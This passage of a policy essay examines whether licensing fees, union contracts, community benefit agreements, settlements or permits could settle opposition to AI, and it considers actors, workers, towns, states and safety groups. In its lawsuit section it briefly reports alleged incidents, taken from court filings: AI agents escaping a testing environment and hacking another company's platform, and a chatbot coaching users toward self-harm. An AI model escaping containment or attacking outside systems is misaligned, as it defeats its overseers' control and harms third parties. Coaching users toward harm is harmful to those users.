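The gap can be especially wide in science. According to *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models*, academic researchers seldom earn money directly from what they publish, so they may get nothing when a journal publisher licenses their articles. In music, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that one track can involve several singers, a songwriter, a producer, sound engineers and a musician whose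 work it samples.

Creators have some protection if the law fixes their share, as it did for performers and songwriters in the 1992 levy on digital recorders. A compulsory license or levy for AI could also fix their share, but creators would still lose the power to refuse. Nguyen and Porter worry that licensing could pay creators "symbolic amounts" for giving up control.

Hutiri and colleagues, who work for Sony's AI research division, doubt that selling training rights is a good deal even for owners. Once a model has learned from a music catalog, a developer can train later models on that model's output and may not need the catalog again. They propose letting owners set conditions each time someone asks for a song that draws on an artist's work. For example, a singer could permit private use of her voice but forbid its use in advertisements.

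### Do license fees protect the largest AI companies?

A company that trained its models before a license requirement took effect would have used the works for free, while a later rival would have to pay. Samuelson expects established AI companies to be happy "to have the ladder pulled up behind them." She also worries about graduate students and other nonprofit researchers who build their own models, because courts deciding cases about large companies may not consider these researchers.

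ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) argues that only a few large AI companies will be able to buy high-quality data, mainly because they can outbid startups in individual deals. It gives this as a reason for a compulsory or collective license that offers everyone access on standard terms.

How much a fee protects large companies depends on how the law calculates it. A flat fee of $100 million would be half a percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but twice the revenue of a startup that takes in $50 million. A fee of 1 percent of revenue would cost the large company $200 million and the startup $500,000, and a researcher with no revenue would owe nothing. The compulsory license for cable television already charges small systems lower rates.

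A levy on sales of AI services could also remove the head start. Unlike a fee on each new training run, it would apply to models that companies had already trained and to those trained in countries that don't require a license.

An owner can also keep a startup out of the market by refusing to sell to it at any price, as Thomson Reuters did with Ross. A compulsory license would have let Ross pay to use the headnotes, much as the 1909 law let Aeolian's competitors record popular songs.

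## Which other opposition to advanced AI could be settled by payment?

Most opponents of AI have no copyright to license. They include workers who could lose their jobs, towns that don't want data centers, and people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Whether money could settle their objections depends mostly on what they want and whether they can withhold something that AI companies or employers need.

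| Opponents | Main demand | What they can withhold | What money could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen actors and writers | Consent, pay and limits on AI substitutes | Their work, and for actors their faces and voices | Lost work and the use of a likeness |
| Workers with little bargaining power | Keeping their jobs | Very little once the AI system works | Lost wages, if an employer or government chooses to pay |
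| Towns near planned data centers | Lower costs, or no data center | Zoning and building approval | Most local costs |
| States suing AI developers | Penalties and safeguards | An end to the lawsuit | The penalties |
| People who fear a catastrophe | A halt to the most advanced AI | Nothing, unless a court or legislature helps them | Almost nothing |

Many people belong to more than one group. An actor who accepts a fee for a digital copy of her face may still want Congress to stop the most advanced models.

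### Actors, writers and other workers

Screen actors have a strong position because studios want their faces and voices. In June 2026, members of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA ratified a four-year contract with studios and streaming services, which union leaders say protects members against AI-generated actors (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*).

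The contract builds on one that ended a long strike in 2023, whose terms for digital replicas worked much like a negotiated license. A studio generally needed an actor's consent to make a replica. If it used the replica in the same film, it paid for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. An actor whose replica replaced three days of work at $1,200 a day would earn $3,600.

The 2023 contract had weaker rules for synthetic actors that don't copy a real person. A studio that used one in place of a human had to notify the union and bargain over payment, but it didn't have to agree to pay. The Writers Guild's 2023 contract mainly restricted what studios could do with AI. For example, they couldn't require writers to use it. The guild also reserved the right to argue that studios aren't allowed to train AI on members' scripts, which left that dispute unresolved. Its members approved their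 own four-year contract in April 2026.

SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) presents the AI terms alongside higher minimum pay and a plan to merge two pension funds. The studios also wanted the contract to last four years instead of the usual three, and the union agreed only after they offered enough in return. Because the two sides bargained over all of this together, it's hard to tell how much the AI terms cost the studios.

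The vote is also weak evidence that actors are content with those terms. About 91 percent of the ballots favored the deal, but only about 19 percent of eligible members voted, so roughly one eligible member in six voted for it. Ray (2026) reports in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* that in October members also ratified four-year contracts for television animation.

Actors can withhold their work, as studio musicians could withhold new recordings in 1942. But their union's next full negotiation is due in 2030, and by then studios may have synthetic actors that audiences like. A strike would cost the studios less if they could keep filming without the strikers.

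A customer-service worker usually has less to bargain with. Once an AI system can answer the calls, the employer doesn't need the worker's face, voice or consent. Governments sometimes compensate such workers anyway. From 1962, the US Trade Adjustment Assistance program offered retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs to imports, though it stopped taking new petitions in 2022. A similar program for AI would depend on voters and legislators, because the workers couldn't force employers to pay.

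### Towns that refuse data centers

Data centers house the computers that train and run AI models, and companies usually need local approval to build them. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reports more than 300 temporary or permanent bans across the United States between 2023 and June 2026, the vast majority in 2026.

Voters have also supported restrictions on data centers. By November 4, communities had voted on 47 local measures in 2026, and voters favored tighter control in 46 of them, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Measures are more likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so these results don't show how common opposition is across American towns.

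*Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) reports that in September most bans were in metropolitan areas, although most new facilities were planned for rural ones. Two months later, voters in small and rural communities approved dozens of restrictions, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Ballot Measures Pass by Wide Margins in Dozens of Communities*. If that continues, companies will have fewer easy alternatives when a city turns them down.

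CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counts at least 26 resolutions, moratoria and bans in California between June and late October. That figure includes proposals, and adding it to the national counts would probably count some restrictions twice.

A moratorium, or temporary pause, leaves more room for a deal than a permanent ban. In November the city council in Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium until June 30, 2027, to give officials more time to consider regulations. Chang reports that communities have also used pauses to negotiate benefits. One way to secure these is a community benefit agreement, a contract in which a developer promises things such as money, jobs or road repairs in return for local support. Restrictions are easier to count than signed agreements, so it's hard to say how often a pause ends in payment.

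Suppose, with invented figures, that building a data center in a town of 8,000 households would save a company $40 million a year compared with its next-best site. The 500 nearest households would each lose $10,000 a year to noise and lower property values, and the other 7,500 would each pay $200 a year more for electricity. The total cost to the town would be $6.5 million a year, so the company could compensate every household in full and still save $33.5 million a year.

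But how the town divides the money matters too. If the company paid every household $1,000 a year, it would spend $8 million, more than the total cost. Most households would gain $800, so the town would probably vote yes, but the nearest 500, who have the best reason to object, would still lose $9,000 each. Households in neighboring towns might also face higher electricity bills without getting a vote or a payment.

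Each town that refuses a company can raise the price a willing town charges, because the company's next-best site becomes worse. A statewide moratorium, however, stops willing towns from selling their approval at all. New York has imposed the first such moratorium on very large new data centers, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that other states have hesitated to follow, even though in most of them at least one city or county has moved to pause construction.

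Disputes over data centers resemble Europe's fight over genetically modified crops because governments control the approvals and answer to voters. But many of the complaints are about electricity, water, noise and infrastructure, and a company can reduce these problems or pay to offset them. Residents who object to AI itself would still vote against a data center even if the company did so.

### A lawsuit and a bill to stop advanced AI

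On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best on that date, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

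The nonprofit plaintiffs cite recent incidents as well as future risks. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a testing environment and hacked another company's platform. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the developers have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped."

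The nonprofits are suing under California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction or the return of money, but not damages. Private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property, which is probably why the nonprofits emphasize that they diverted resources from other work to deal with AI, a claim described in Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A complete victory would give them a halt but no compensation for the danger. No court had ruled by November 13, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

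State governments have asked for both money and restrictions. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). California also seeks civil penalties and an injunction in its separate suit over the July attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

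These suits could settle for a payment plus safeguards. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the eight states' claims resemble ones that Meta had recently settled. Florida's September request that a judge bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight is harder to settle with a payment. That request was still pending in mid-November. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though the filing may not have caused the pause.

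In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. By their own summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would:

- permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity
- pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place
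- punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with a "corporate death penalty"
- commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence

The summary includes no way for developers to pay to continue. The ban could also cover more than many people mean by "superintelligence," since a system that only matches humans across many tasks might qualify.

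The bill had not become law by early December. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Democrats won back control of Congress in November, which may help the sponsors in 2027. They will have to reintroduce the bill, because unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could still veto it.

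### Why payment would leave the danger in place

If a website's free downloads cost Dora $5,000 in sales, paying her $5,000 makes up for the loss. But if Public Citizen accepted $5 billion to drop its lawsuit, the models would be just as dangerous, and the money wouldn't compensate the billions of other people a catastrophe could harm.

Making developers pay for the harm they cause could give them a reason to be careful, but this works badly for very large disasters. The harm could exceed what the developer is able to pay, and if a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $1 trillion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, a court can't collect more than that, so the developer's expected liability is only $10 billion. The developer would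 go ahead for an expected profit of $20 billion, even though the expected harm is 50 times that profit.

Insurance doesn't remove this limit. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned investors in November that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

A large enough charge before training could stop the developer, but it would then work as a ban. A smaller charge could reduce the danger if it paid for better safeguards or fell when a developer took fewer risks. Opponents might reasonably accept a deal like that, but their reason would be the change in the developer's behavior rather than the money they received.

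### Government permits for new models

In 2026 the US government began influencing which AI models companies could release. This concerns government permits, though many writers call it "licensing."

Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that an executive order from June 2 directed security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. Developers could then volunteer an unreleased model to find out whether it was powerful enough for government review, which could take up to 30 days (HSF Kramer, 2026). NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order expressly says it doesn't authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting."

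The government soon did much more than the order described. That month it used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). The controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and the related Mythos model from public access until July 1. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also came under pressure and said it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted.

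The liberal Center for American Progress considers the system "voluntary" in name only, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise." Cato also objects that the government restricted Fable without publishing an expert evaluation. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) explains that in October the administration still hadn't released the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

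Permits could satisfy people who mainly want someone outside the company to test a model before its public release. They would need to trust the tests, which is hard when the rules are secret. A permanent system would also be more secure if a law authorized it. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) criticizes the executive order for relying on broad presidential discretion and bypassing the usual rulemaking process.

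Permits could also divide the supporters of the Sanders and Casar bill. The bill would let the new agency approve some advanced systems but would permanently ban superintelligence. If Congress passed only the approval process, supporters who wanted careful development might be satisfied, leaving those who wanted the ban without their support.

Other opponents would have good reasons to stay unsatisfied. California's complaint concerns experimental models that OpenAI was testing, so a permit for public release wouldn't have prevented the July attack. The nonprofits want limits on development for the same reason. Permits also do little once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then copy and run the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that the developer loses control at that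 point.

In September, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary White House accord that asks companies to commission outside safety checks, but EconoTimes reports that it has no penalties. Some AI users have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that a public agreement to slow down illegally restrained competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A slowdown required by Congress wouldn't raise this antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement with competitors.

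### Does the copyright history apply here?

AI is already widely used, which makes a complete ban harder, as it did with video recorders. But wide use doesn't necessarily lead to payment for opponents. In the earlier disputes, payment was somewhat more common when a technology had few existing users.

AI companies can afford large payments. Anthropic planned to raise up to $64.35 billion in a November share sale, according to EconoTimes, and its $1.5 billion settlement with book owners is about 2 percent of that. This makes deals over wages or local costs more likely, but it doesn't help with objections that money can't settle.

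Payment can also split a coalition. Actors with a good contract might lose interest in a pause on AI, and a town with a generous benefit agreement might stop fighting construction. The remaining opponents, who fear a catastrophe, could then be outvoted in Congress although nobody had paid them or changed their minds. Someone looking only at the deals might wrongly conclude that payment had settled all the opposition.

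A stronger reason to doubt the comparison is that a songwriter who sells a license mostly gives up her own income, while an environmental or safety group can't consent to a danger on behalf of everyone else. Another is that some people object to building superintelligence on principle, much as some Europeans objected to genetically modified crops.

The number of governments that must agree also matters. Congress could settle the American dispute over cable television alone. Preventing superintelligence would require cooperation from every country capable of building it, which is why Sanders and Casar call for international agreements and export controls. A company looking for a data center site, however, needs approval in only one suitable place.

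Finally, AI could replace the people who would otherwise bargain over it. If AI can do more of a job each year, workers gradually lose bargaining power, and employers have a reason to delay a deal. Workers who expect AI to replace them should probably bargain early, as the Pacific dockworkers did. If AI eventually outperformed people at nearly every job, most workers could no longer bargain by withholding their labor, and any continuing payments would depend on the law.

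### What to expect by the end of 2030

The history gives reason to expect different outcomes for each group. The end of 2030 is a reasonable cutoff because the actors' contract will have expired by then.

| Group | Expectation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen actors | If studios still want real actors' likenesses, they will keep paying for replicas. If audiences accept synthetic actors, fees for those will be small or absent. | The next contract keeps consent and pay for replicas but sets little or no fee for synthetic actors | Studios stop paying for replicas they still use, or agree to large fees for popular synthetic actors |
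| Workers with little bargaining power | If governments don't act, most will get no more than ordinary severance. | Large AI-related layoffs without special compensation | Many employers create compensation funds without a law or a strike threat |
| Towns near data centers | If the main complaints are about local costs, many temporary pauses will end in approval with payments and conditions. | Towns lift moratoria after companies agree to cover electricity or infrastructure costs | Most pauses become permanent bans despite generous offers |
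| States suing AI developers | If no court rules decisively first, most will settle for penalties and safeguards. | Settlements that allow development to continue under outside monitoring | States turn down large penalties and insist on a halt |
| People who fear a catastrophe | If developers offer only money, these groups will keep fighting. If Congress creates strict permits, some will accept them and others will still seek a ban. | Groups end lawsuits or campaigns only in return for enforceable limits | Leading groups accept money and drop their demands while development continues unchanged |
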